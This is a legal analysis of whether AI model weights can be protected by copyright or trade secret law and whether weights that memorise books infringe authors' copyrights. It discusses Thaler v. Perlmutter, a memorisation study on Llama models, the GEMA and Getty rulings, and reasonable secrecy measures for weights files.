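Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as the author, and protection lasts 50 years. A developer that organised and paid for a training run fits this description well. The web model's developer could claim copyright in its weights even if it admitted that nobody wrote them. The butler's developer could use the section as a fallback if a court found that its staff were not the authors.

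According to the UK Government, the provision for works without a human author was meant for things like statistical data, weather maps and the output of expert systems, which are arguably closer to weights than to an AI-generated picture. The developer would still need to show that weights are a literary work, most likely as a computer program, and that they are original. Originality would be hard to show, because courts now require an author's own intellectual creation, with a personal touch, and these works have no human author. The Government doubts that a court would say the provision can never apply, but no case shows how it would apply. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar rules, also largely untested.

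In its March 2026 report, the Government proposed removing the provision, having found little evidence that anyone uses it. In the online survey, 78% of those who answered the questions about it did not want to keep it. The Government also argued that AI output now costs very little to produce, so creators need no extra incentive. That is true of text and pictures, but the weights of a large model are still expensive to produce. AI companies offered little opposition to the proposal, and OpenAI said it would be unaffected because it does not claim copyright in generated outputs.

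The proposal did not change the law. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) describes repeal as likely but deferred while the Government monitors how people use the provision, and RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* also expects repeal. Until Parliament repeals the section, a developer can try to rely on it, including in a takedown request. A host in the UK that leaves infringing copies up after such a request may become liable for them.

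### Decisions so far

No court or copyright office is known to have accepted any of these claims for weights. Dreyfus wrote in February 2026 that no judicial decision had recognised a separate copyright in a trained model. The US Copyright Office has registered hundreds of works that include AI-generated material, but those registrations are based on people's contributions and don't establish whether copyright covers weights.

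A Chinese case with facts much like those of the butler model came closest to testing the argument. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, trained a model to turn users' photos and videos into animated characters. Douyin used artists' hand-drawn characters paired with real-life data, and kept adjusting the model's architecture and parameters. A company called Yiruike then launched a similar effect in its B612 app. The court found the two models highly similar in structure and data, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences.

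Wininger reports in *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* that the judges ruled for Douyin on 31 March 2025, finding that Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law protected its model and that the Copyright Law did not. They relied on the resources Douyin had invested and the commercial advantage it had gained, neither of which would make it an author. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* reports that the country's highest court added the dispute to its list of typical cases that September, to encourage other courts to decide similar cases the same way. An unfair competition claim suited Douyin because Yiruike was using the model in a competing app, but it would be harder to use against an anonymous uploader who sells nothing.

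## The case that model weights have no copyright

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in only about two pages of a long article that weights probably have no copyright. They argue first that training is largely automatic, so no human is the author of the numbers it produces. They add that weights are functional, and that copyright does not protect purely functional things even when a human made them. They conclude that weights are "likely to be unprotectable in most cases". They also cite scholars who raised similar doubts under Canadian and EU law.

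Some practising lawyers agree. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), whose US chapter comes from the law firm Sidley Austin, calls trained weights unlikely to be copyrightable. The only reason it gives is that weights come from training rather than human authorship. A developer would answer that people design and direct the training, so the dispute is about how much of the result those people determine.

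### Human authorship

The leading decision on human authorship is *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, asked the US Copyright Office to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", an image generated by a system he had built called the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the only author and agreed that the image lacked traditional human authorship. The Office refused. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal because the Copyright Act covers only works that a human being authored in the first instance.

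The judges inferred this from the Act as a whole. It makes authors the first owners of their copyrights, ties most copyrights to the author's lifetime, lets widows and children inherit certain rights, and requires a signature to transfer ownership. A machine can't own property, die, marry or sign. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools.

A developer could respond to the human authorship rule by naming its engineers, rather than its training software, as authors of the weights. It would then claim their work as their employer, which the Act allows if a human created the work. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a person who creates, operates or uses an AI system can be an author, but declined to say how much that person must contribute. Thaler eventually argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he raised the point too late for the court to consider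 it. Mass Law Blog suggests that this might have been his best argument, and a developer would make the same argument about weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the ruling, predicts that the human authorship rule will have little practical effect, because people can name themselves as authors.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. Thaler had asked about AI output made without "a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", according to Baker Botts' *Supreme Court Denies Petition on Copyright Authorship by AI*. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that other cases continue over how much human input is enough for copyright.

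To extend *Thaler* to weights, Henderson and Lemley must show that the engineers contribute too little, and they rely on the Copyright Office for this. In 2023 the Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Someone who asks an AI system for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style leaves the rhymes, words and structure to the system. The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) kept this view, concluding that with current technology, prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes the Office's demonstration, a generated picture of a cat in a robe. The prompt left the cat's breed, colouring and expression to the system, which also added an unrequested human hand.

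Henderson and Lemley think a developer's control over weights is at least as indirect. For example, researchers who want a model to take a particular political viewpoint collect texts that express it and train the model on them until its answers shift, but the training algorithm sets the value of every weight.

Older cases in the U.S. Copyright Office report support the comparison. In *CCNV v. Reid*, a charity conceived a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions, but the courts treated the suggestions as unprotectable ideas and the artist as an author. In *Andrien*, a man who had a printer rescale and reletter maps counted as the maps' author because the printer merely carried out his specific directions. Training is closer to the sculpture case, because engineers don't give the computer a finished set of weights to transcribe.

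An even closer comparison is *Kelley v. Chicago Park District*, which the D.C. Circuit cited. In 2011 a federal appeals court refused copyright to a large wildflower garden that an artist had planted in a Chicago park. He had chosen and laid out the plants, but their colours and shapes came from nature. A developer likewise chooses what goes into training but doesn't determine the form of the resulting weights. The comparison isn't perfect, because the court also objected that a garden keeps changing, which a weights file does not.

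Supporters of protection can point out that the Copyright Office was writing about AI output, not weights, and that courts owe its guidance no deference. They can also point out that a training team makes far more decisions than someone typing a prompt. But many of those decisions are about things like how large each adjustment to the weights should be, and making thousands of them doesn't give anyone control over expression.

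Another reply concerns Henderson and Lemley's point that training is highly random. Cire (2025), in *Holes in U.S. Copyright Office's Guidance for AI-Assisted Works*, objects that randomness means something different for a computer, and that the Office therefore underestimates how much control people have over a model's output. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. A developer who recorded the seed, the order of the data and the hardware settings could in principle repeat a training run and get almost the same weights. But being able to repeat a result doesn't mean the developer chose it. Someone who knows that seed 123 always leads to the same file still can't say beforehand what the file will contain.

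The butler model gives supporters a better argument. The Copyright Office accepts that people keep the copyright in their own work where it remains perceptible in AI output, so if the model recites its writers' lines, the developer still owns those lines. A person who opens the weights file sees only numbers, but the statute allows a work to be perceptible with the help of a machine, and running the model might count. Henderson and Lemley consider whether a developer could deliberately make a model memorise text the developer owns and then object to copying of that text, but they call the idea technically dubious. Even if it worked, it would protect only the memorised text and not the weights themselves, though that might be enough against someone who copied the whole file.

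### Originality and effort

Under *Feist*, the telephone directory case, a developer can't base a copyright on what it spent on training. It has to show creativity, but a slight amount is enough, however crude or obvious.

The developer has a serious policy argument for protection. The D.C. Circuit repeated the Supreme Court's explanation that copyright exists to encourage works "that others might reproduce more cheaply", and a weights file fits that description very well. But judges can't relax the rule in *Feist* for policy reasons, and the D.C. Circuit told Thaler that such arguments were for Congress. The Copyright Office has advised Congress that nobody has made the case for extra protection of AI-generated content. It was considering generated text and pictures, so its advice doesn't settle whether weights deserve their own right.

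The low bar for creativity helps a developer more. If engineers chose some of the training data for reasons of taste, that could be enough for a copyright in the selection. Henderson and Lemley accept that this is possible but call it "murky at best". Most developers start from somebody else's dataset and filter it automatically, and a copyright in the selection would cover only the filtering decisions that people made deliberately and individually.

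The weights would also have to preserve those decisions. Henderson and Lemley point out that one example may change a model's behaviour noticeably while another has no effect, and that a model can lose what it learned from early examples as it trains on later ones. A careful selection of training data can therefore leave little trace in the weights.

### Functionality under section 102(b)

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle or discovery from copyright, whatever form it takes. A cookbook author, for example, can stop people from copying her descriptions but not from cooking the dishes. Henderson and Lemley describe weights as in effect the "procedure" that makes up a model's functionality, which would exclude them from copyright. The way training works supports this view, because the algorithm adjusts weights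 to reduce the model's error, not for aesthetic reasons.

Courts have often applied the exclusion to software. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a US appeals court denied protection to the parts of a program that are necessarily incidental to its function. EU law is similar. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* cites a 2012 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright does not protect a program's functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files.

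Supporters of copyright in weights reply that every program is functional and Congress chose to protect programs anyway. Henderson and Lemley also acknowledge that the defendants in the US cases had generally copied some functional part of a program, such as its interface, and written the rest themselves, whereas someone who downloads leaked weights copies all of them exactly. They answer that nobody writes weights the way programmers write source code, which is also the usual objection to comparing weights with compiled code.

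That answer is about authorship, so the argument from functionality depends on authorship more than it appears to, at least after a leak. If a court decided that the engineers authored the weights, Henderson and Lemley would need another reason to treat exact copying of weights differently from exact copying of a program.

Functionality would still limit what the developer owned. Chambers explains that courts assessing infringement generally disregard elements dictated by efficiency or by an outside constraint such as compatibility. Much of each number in a weights file reflects whatever reduced the error, so a court would disregard that part. Some of it reflects chance, such as the random starting values and the order of the examples, which efficiency didn't dictate but nobody authored. To own anything beyond that, the developer must show that somebody's creative choices also shaped the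 numbers. It is hard to think of any such choices for the web model, but the character's way of speaking is the obvious candidate for the butler model.

Even this might not be enough, because copyright does not protect style. Another company is free to write and train its own sardonic butler. If 2,000 conversations give a model a certain manner but none of the actual lines, the weights may contain nothing from the writers' work that copyright protects.

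Patent law often covers inventions that copyright excludes as functional, but it is unlikely to cover weights. Chambers advises that bare numbers do not fall into any patentable category under US law. A developer could argue that copyright should fill this gap, but Section 102(b) excludes procedures and systems from copyright whether or not they can be patented.

### Merger

Under the related doctrine of merger, courts refuse to protect an expression if there are very few ways, or only one, to express the idea, because copyright would give its owner control of the idea itself. Henderson and Lemley raise merger only for the software that runs the weights, not for the weights themselves. They cite *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a case about printer toner cartridges, in which the court said that copyright generally does not cover a code sequence that a component must contain to be compatible.

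Applying the doctrine to weights raises a mathematical problem, because some ways of reordering them leave the model's behavior unchanged. In two consecutive layers of a network, the first produces a list of values h = f(W₁x + b₁), where f acts on each value separately, and the second multiplies that list by another grid of weights, W₂. If someone shuffles the rows of W₁ and the entries of b₁, and shuffles the columns of W₂ in the same way, the values in h change order, but each is still multiplied by the same weights in the next layer. The model therefore gives the same output for every input, apart from tiny rounding differences.

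If h contains 1,000 values, there are 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits. Each order gives a different file but, for practical purposes, the same model. Training again from another random start would produce still more files that work about equally well. Merger therefore looks like a poor defence, because many different arrangements of numbers can produce even the exact behaviour of one model. But these alternatives don't help the developer prove authorship, since nobody chose among them for any expressive reason.

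A narrower argument relies on compatibility. Some people publish a weight delta, a file of differences that works only with the original weights. Someone who wants to use a delta made for LLaMA needs LLaMA's exact numbers, and might cite *Lexmark* to justify copying them. This argument seems weak, because *Lexmark* involved a short program on a cartridge rather than an entire model, and because anyone could create the need for compatibility by publishing a delta.

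### The four grounds in the 2023 counter notice

The counter notice about llama-dl that circulates online, apparently drafted by a chatbot, gives four arguments that LLaMA has no copyright. People are likely to use these arguments again, whether or not anyone sent the notice.

Its first ground is that Meta trained LLaMA on publicly available data, most of which was already in the public domain. This confuses being publicly available with being in the public domain. Material is in the public domain when no copyright covers it, for instance because the copyright has expired. Most web pages are free to read, but copyright covers them from the moment they are written, without registration or even publication.

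The argument would fail even if all of the data were in the public domain, because people can make new copyrighted works from unprotected material. The US Copyright Office mentions a book that its publishers attributed to spirits. A federal appeals court held that the supposed divine messages had no copyright, but the human compilation of them did. A sounder argument is that Meta can't claim other people's web pages as its own creative work, but that doesn't settle whether Meta added something of its own.

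The notice next argues that neural networks learn facts and ideas, which copyright does not protect. But copyright still protects the way an author presents facts, as in a biography. The notice applies its argument to LLaMA's outputs and underlying structure. Meta had not complained about the outputs. The argument is stronger for the structure, since Chambers regards a model's overall design as an idea. But the design is separate from the weights, and Meta had already described LLaMA's design in a research paper.

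A subtler version of the argument would treat the weights themselves as facts, because training discovers patterns in language much as a surveyor discovers the height of a mountain. At most, this makes the patterns facts and the weights one way of recording them. Two training runs on the same data produce different weights, whereas two surveyors who measure the same mountain should get the same height.

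The notice's third ground is merger, the claim that the information in LLaMA is inseparable from its expression. That is hard to maintain when many different files would do the same job. The fourth ground, functionality, is the strongest. The notice describes the weights and biases as an arrangement that makes the model work and contains no creative expression, which is close to Henderson and Lemley's second argument. But it doesn't explain why the same reasoning would not also defeat copyright in ordinary programs.

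The draft omits the human authorship argument, which Henderson and Lemley put first, and the fact that llama-dl contained a download script and no weights. Both omissions would matter more in court than to GitHub, which leaves the parties to resolve the merits of the claim.

### Facts about training that a court would need

The legal arguments depend on facts that developers seldom publish, such as who chose the training data and why. Henderson and Lemley note in an early draft of their article that preparing the data often takes considerable human effort and decision-making. The effort is irrelevant after *Feist*, but the decisions might support a copyright claim if they were creative. Internal records could show whether engineers chose data by test scores alone or, for example, preferred certain writers because they liked their style.

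An expert could also test how much the human choices affected the weights. The butler's developer could repeat the tuning several times with the same conversations and different random seeds, then several times with the same seed and conversations by other writers. Comparing the resulting files would show how much the numbers depend on the writing and how much on chance. Comparing the answers would show whether the model reproduces lines from the conversations or only imitates their style. This would be cheap for a small model, but repeating the training run of a very large one could cost as much as the original, so the experts would probably have to extrapolate from smaller models.

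It would also matter who wrote the tuning examples. Stanford researchers built Alpaca partly from text generated by an OpenAI model. If the butler's conversations had come from a chatbot, the developer would lose most of its best evidence of human authorship. The same problem arises if AI agents choose the data or plan the training. Chambers warns that the case for human authorship gets weaker as an agent takes over more of the decisions, at least for works such as text and images.

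Some engineers edit weights directly. Henderson and Lemley cite methods for changing particular behaviours in a finished model, though most of what a model does still comes from automatic training. Such an edit would be the clearest case of a person deciding what specific weights should do. A court would have to decide whether the edit was creative or merely corrected a fault, and any copyright would cover only the edited part.

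Morgan Lewis advises companies to document what people contributed to AI-assisted works, for example by keeping their prompts. A model developer could similarly keep drafts of its tuning examples, the instructions given to the people who wrote them, and notes on why the team kept some examples and rejected others.

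## Claims by authors whose works a model has memorised

A weights file may contain copies of other people's works, whether or not the developer owns a copyright in the weights. A novelist whose book is among them could object to anyone who distributes the file, including the developer. Mark Lemley, who with Henderson doubts that developers have a copyright in weights, also co-wrote the main study behind this argument. The two views are compatible, because a photocopy of a novel contains the novelist's work even though the person who made it has no copyright in the photocopy.

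### How weights can hold a text

During training, a language model mostly learns general patterns such as grammar. It also becomes able to reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that appear many times in the data. Researchers call this memorisation.

Franceschelli and colleagues demonstrate memorisation with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence the linguist Noam Chomsky made up to show that a sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense. A model that had learned only the general patterns of English would give almost every word of it a low probability. After "Colorless", Llama 3 70B gave "green" a probability of 20%, compared with 0.3% for colours such as red or blue. It gave each of the remaining words more than 90%.

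Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. A weights file holds only numbers, but so does a DVD, which needs a player to decode the film. If a model continues a novel word for word from its opening line, the novel must be in the weights, because the inference software doesn't contain it.

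The comparison with a DVD is imperfect because a DVD plays the same film every time. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it may produce the passage once in three attempts or once in a million. The result can also depend heavily on the prompt, for example if the prompt supplies half the text. A court therefore needs to know how much of a particular book the model reproduces, and how easily.

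### A measurement on Llama 3.1 70B

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Shawn Presser, who later published the llama-dl script, assembled Books3 in 2020, and Meta trained its Llama models on it.

The researchers took a window of 100 tokens at the start of a book, then moved it forward ten characters at a time until they reached the end. In each window they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of 50 separate ones:

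p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The product shrinks fast, so even if the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, p is only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They then calculated the share of the book's characters that fell inside at least one extracted passage.

The share was about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows how the share changes as the required probability rises. It includes the largest of the four LLaMA models that leaked in 2023 and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta.

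| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

To check that lucky guesses weren't inflating the results, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting data for Llama 3.1. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. In one of these books, no other passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being reproduced.

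A pirate could not get a book this way, because the prompts already contain so much of its text. The researchers therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of *Harry Potter*'s first line, and had it continue from its own output 50 tokens at a time, using a method that always gives the same result. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they inserted the next chapter heading whenever it did. The model produced nearly the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

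*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and most models had memorised almost nothing of most of the books. These are minimum figures, though, because longer prompts reveal more memorisation. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the measured share rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers supplied 800 tokens instead of 50.

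### Courts on whether the model is a copy

Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta in 2023, claiming among other things that LLaMA was a derivative work of their books. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed that claim in November 2023. According to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*, he called it nonsensical because nobody could regard the models as a recasting or adaptation of the books. The authors had not alleged that LLaMA could reproduce any of their text, so the ruling is little guide to how a judge would treat a model that recites a novel. Kadrey would probably still lose, given the figures for *Sandman Slim*, but Ta-Nehisi Coates, who joined the case, would have a better argument because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of his *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

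A German court had evidence of memorisation and reached the opposite result. GEMA, which licenses music on behalf of songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that the lyrics' presence in the models was a reproduction under German copyright law. According to the headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), this is because the model fixes the work in physical form and people can perceive it indirectly. This reasoning is very close to the American definition of a copy.

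The Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI could not rely on the EU exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied the exception to the copies made while preparing the training data, but not to training itself. The court also ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, which lists an appeal as pending.

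German scholars disagree about the ruling. Förster (2026), a law professor, cites Hofmann, who finds it convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction to cover an accidental side effect of training. Peukert's objection is hard to reconcile with the *Harry Potter* experiment, although it fits most of the other 200 books well. Wyczik's point about accident would matter less in the United States, where direct infringement requires no intent.

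A week before the Munich ruling, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the English High Court decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, outside the UK, and during the trial Getty dropped its claim about the training. Getty argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability AI had infringed copyright by importing it. The judge accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that the weights were not a copy of Getty's works and did not store one, so importing them did not infringe.

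This conflicts with the Munich decision less than it seems to. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. Getty argued that a model can be an infringing copy because of how it was made, even if it contains nothing of the originals. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, calling this a "pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers may differ, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. Even if Getty loses, a novelist who can extract a book from a language model could still claim that the model stores a copy of it.

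The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still count as copies. The evidence was weaker than in the *Harry Potter* experiment, since GEMA had entered some prompts more than 100 times (Reed Smith, *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*). The court still held Suno responsible because the prompts specified only the lyrics and a musical style. It ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works as parameters and to stop offering the model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

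### What section 103(a) could take from the developer

Memorised text could also narrow the developer's own copyright, if it has one. Under section 103(a) of the US Copyright Act, copyright in a compilation or derivative work does not cover any part that unlawfully uses someone else's copyrighted material. If the developer sued someone for posting leaked weights, the defendant could raise this rule by showing that the model reproduces books the developer never licensed.

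The defence works only if the developer's use was unlawful, so it fails if that use was fair. Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that Meta's copying of the plaintiffs' books for training was fair use. His reasoning, which the lawyer Barry Sookman quotes, depends heavily on the evidence in that case. Meta's use was highly transformative (it served a very different purpose from the originals), and the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence that AI-written books would dilute the market for theirs. Other plaintiffs may do better. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence from Ross, a company that had copied Thomson Reuters' legal material to build its training data. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reports that the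 Munich court, applying US law to Suno's training in America, also found no fair use. The court said Meta's case was different because Suno's model reproduced the originals for users.

A court would also have to decide which part of the weights loses protection. According to the congressional report on the 1976 Act, an unauthorised translation of a novel gets no copyright at all, because every line derives from the novel. The owner of a poetry anthology, however, can still sue someone who copies the whole book, even if one of the poems was used without permission. A model resembles the anthology in that the memorised books are a small fraction of its training data, but it resembles the translation in that nobody can cut *Harry Potter* out of the file. A judge would probably hesitate to strip an entire model of protection because of a few books, but would have no obvious way to strip only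 part of it.

This defence is risky for an uploader, because to use it he has to prove that the file he posted contains other people's books, which he also had no licence to distribute.

### Notices against weights that the developer publishes

Authors could make the same argument against an official release. A publisher could send the host a notice that names *Harry Potter* as the copyrighted work and gives the URL of the Llama 3.1 70B page. The host would have the usual incentive to remove the file on receiving the notice. If Meta sent a counter notice, the publisher would have to sue to keep the model offline. The publisher would start from a stronger position than Meta had over LLaMA, because novels are clearly protected by copyright.

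The dispute would then depend on whether the weights contain the novel and whether distributing them is fair use. Under *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a federal appeals court ruling, a publisher would have to consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. The ruling for Meta would not settle whether distributing the weights is fair use, because it concerned copying books for training. Cooper and colleagues argue that a copy used only inside a company is easier to defend than a model that the company distributes to the public as its product. They think fair use could still cover the model, particularly if it mostly produces new text.

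Hugging Face recorded 105,029 downloads of Llama 3.1 70B in May 2025 alone, and each could count as distributing a copy of every book the model has memorised. Courts count statutory damages per book, not per download, but they could also order the destruction of infringing copies. Many fine-tuned versions on other pages probably contain the same text, and authors would need to send separate notices for them.

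A closed model gives authors no downloadable file to target, even if it has memorised just as much. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open-weight models more harshly, though they would not protect every developer regardless of how it trained its model. Removing duplicate texts from the training data reduces memorisation, but Meta's models memorised more with each generation from LLaMA 1 to Llama 3.

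### Whether Meta contradicted itself

Meta's claims that copying the books was fair use and that it owns LLaMA are legally compatible, though commentators who found its takedown notices ironic had a fair moral complaint. The first claim depends on whether Meta was allowed to copy the books, and the second on whether its staff added original expression. A parody can borrow from a song under fair use and still have its own copyright, so nobody may sell copies of the parody without permission.

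Meta's fair use argument also wouldn't excuse most of the people who shared LLaMA. Meta said it had turned books into something with a different purpose. Someone who reposts the weights unchanged, for others to use as Meta intended, can't claim the same. A researcher who downloaded them to study how models memorise text would have a better claim to fair use, and could quote Meta's arguments in support.

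Meta's main difficulty would be describing the weights in a way that supports both its defence against authors and its own copyright claim. AI companies sued by authors tend to argue that a model contains only statistical correlations and no expression, but that argument makes it harder to claim the weights as an original work. Meta could reply that the weights contain its own expression and none of the novelist's. It would then have to explain how its engineers' choices survived training when the words of the books did not. The *Harry Potter* experiment suggests that the words of some books survived very well.

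Section 103(a) connects the two positions more directly, because a developer that loses on fair use may also lose part of its copyright. Meta never sued anyone over the LLaMA leak, so it has not had to reconcile the two positions before a judge.

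## The case for trade secret protection, and what publication does to it

A developer that sues over a stolen trade secret has to prove that somebody misappropriated a secret, but it doesn't have to explain whose expression the weights contain. For a weights file, misappropriation is easier to prove than authorship. Chambers describes trade secret law and contract as the primary protections for weights in the United States.

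Lerner and Passamaneck (2024), in *Untangling The Legal Complexities Of Trade Secrets And AI*, point out that federal law doesn't require a trade secret to have a human creator. It defines the owner as whoever has rightful title to the information, or a licence in it. Functional information can also qualify, since formulas and manufacturing processes are typical trade secrets. The cost of training, which is irrelevant to copyright after *Feist*, helps to show that the weights are worth keeping secret. If a model has memorised *Harry Potter*, the novel's text isn't secret, but the rest of the weights file still can be.

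Trade secret protection also lasts indefinitely and requires no registration. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on a legal scholars' blog, calls weights potential trade secrets and notes that AI companies already treat them that way. OpenAI, for example, published the weights of one model but withheld those of its other ChatGPT models. However, a company can lose this protection when the secret gets out.

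### The federal definition

The main federal statute, the *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (DTSA), lets an owner sue if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Most states have similar laws based on a model statute, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers all forms of scientific, technical and economic information, including formulas, programs and codes. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

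Until 2016, the definition of a trade secret depended on what "the public" knew. Congress then replaced "the public" with "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information. For weights, this means people who could profit from the model, such as a rival company that would save the cost of training its own. A model that the developer gives to researchers for free can still qualify, because potential value is enough. But secrecy can lose its value. Once Meta had released Llama 2 for anyone to download, it would have been harder to argue that keeping the first LLaMA secret was worth much.

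Proskauer's *Two Notable Tech Law Decisions That Closed Out the Summer* reports that a federal appeals court rejected a trade secret claim over account passwords in 2025. Weights differ from passwords, though a defendant might object that a weights file is only a string of numbers. A password is useful only for what it opens, whereas a model uses the numbers in its weights file to compute its output.

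Lerner and Passamaneck warn that companies training on similar data with the same open-source code may think they own a secret that is widely known. This risk is greater for training methods than for weights, because two training runs produce different weights. A developer that fine-tunes a public open-weight model can claim as secret only what its own tuning changed. Rivals may train a model to imitate another model's answers, but that gives them a similar model, not the original weights.

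Plaintiffs must also identify their secret precisely. In *T2 Modus v. Williams-Arowolo* (2023), a federal court in Texas rejected labels such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" as a description of what the defendant had taken. This requirement is unusually easy for a developer suing over a leak to meet, because it can point to one exact file.

### Whether the protective steps were reasonable

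Under California's standard jury instructions, which at least one federal court has used in a DTSA case, jurors weigh factors such as whether the company marked the information as confidential, limited access to people with a business reason, required confidentiality agreements, and protected this particular information instead of relying on its general security. They also consider whether the company failed to take other reasonable measures that were available. Lerner and Passamaneck note that courts take a company's size and sophistication into account, so a large AI developer can expect a stricter standard than a start-up.

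Trade secret protection requires reasonable security, not perfect security. Rowe (2007), in *Saving Trade Secret Disclosures on the Internet Through Sequential Preservation*, cites a California case in which the judge found that the Church of Scientology had made reasonable efforts to protect its confidential teachings. The church had used locked cabinets, alarms, security staff, photo identification and confidentiality agreements. The teachings got out anyway, so a leak doesn't by itself prove that the owner was careless.

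Weights that never leave the developer's servers are the easiest to protect as trade secrets, because ordinary prompting does not reveal them. The main risks are employees and intruders. Chambers advises controls designed for AI, such as tiered access, encryption, monitoring for unauthorised extraction, and procedures for staff who join or leave. A developer that did all this would probably satisfy a jury that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, but one that let any engineer copy the file to a laptop might not, particularly if it could afford better controls.

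Sending the weights to selected researchers needn't destroy the secret, as long as the researchers owe a duty of confidence. The DVD industry shared a secret more widely with CSS, the system that scrambles films on DVDs. Every manufacturer of players needed the technology to unscramble the films, so the industry licensed it on confidential terms and gave each licensee its own key. A trial judge in California found these efforts to keep the technology secret reasonable.

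A ban on commercial use in the researchers' licence limits what they may do with the weights, but it doesn't clearly require them to keep the weights secret. Meta's case-by-case approval of LLaMA applicants would have helped it in a trade secret suit, but a defendant could have quoted the senators who wrote to Meta after the leak. They asked about keeping LLaMA on Meta's own servers, which is very close to the jury's question about measures the company could have taken but didn't.

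Customers who run a model on their own machines are harder to control. They may have a good reason to want the file, such as keeping patients' records inside a hospital, but any of their employees could leak it, as happened to Mistral in 2024. Encryption offers limited protection because the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. According to Written Description, courts defer heavily to contractual limits on users and to technical barriers such as passwords and compiled code. But some courts have held that a seller forfeits secrecy in software features that are plainly visible to users who have no duty of confidentiality.

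A signed agreement with a few business customers, backed by access controls, is likely to count as a reasonable measure to keep the weights secret. Putting the weights inside an app that millions of people install is much riskier, even if the app has terms of use. Reverse engineering (working backwards from a product to learn how it works) is not improper under the DTSA, so the developer would probably need an enforceable contract that forbade extracting the weights to make a claim against a user who did so.

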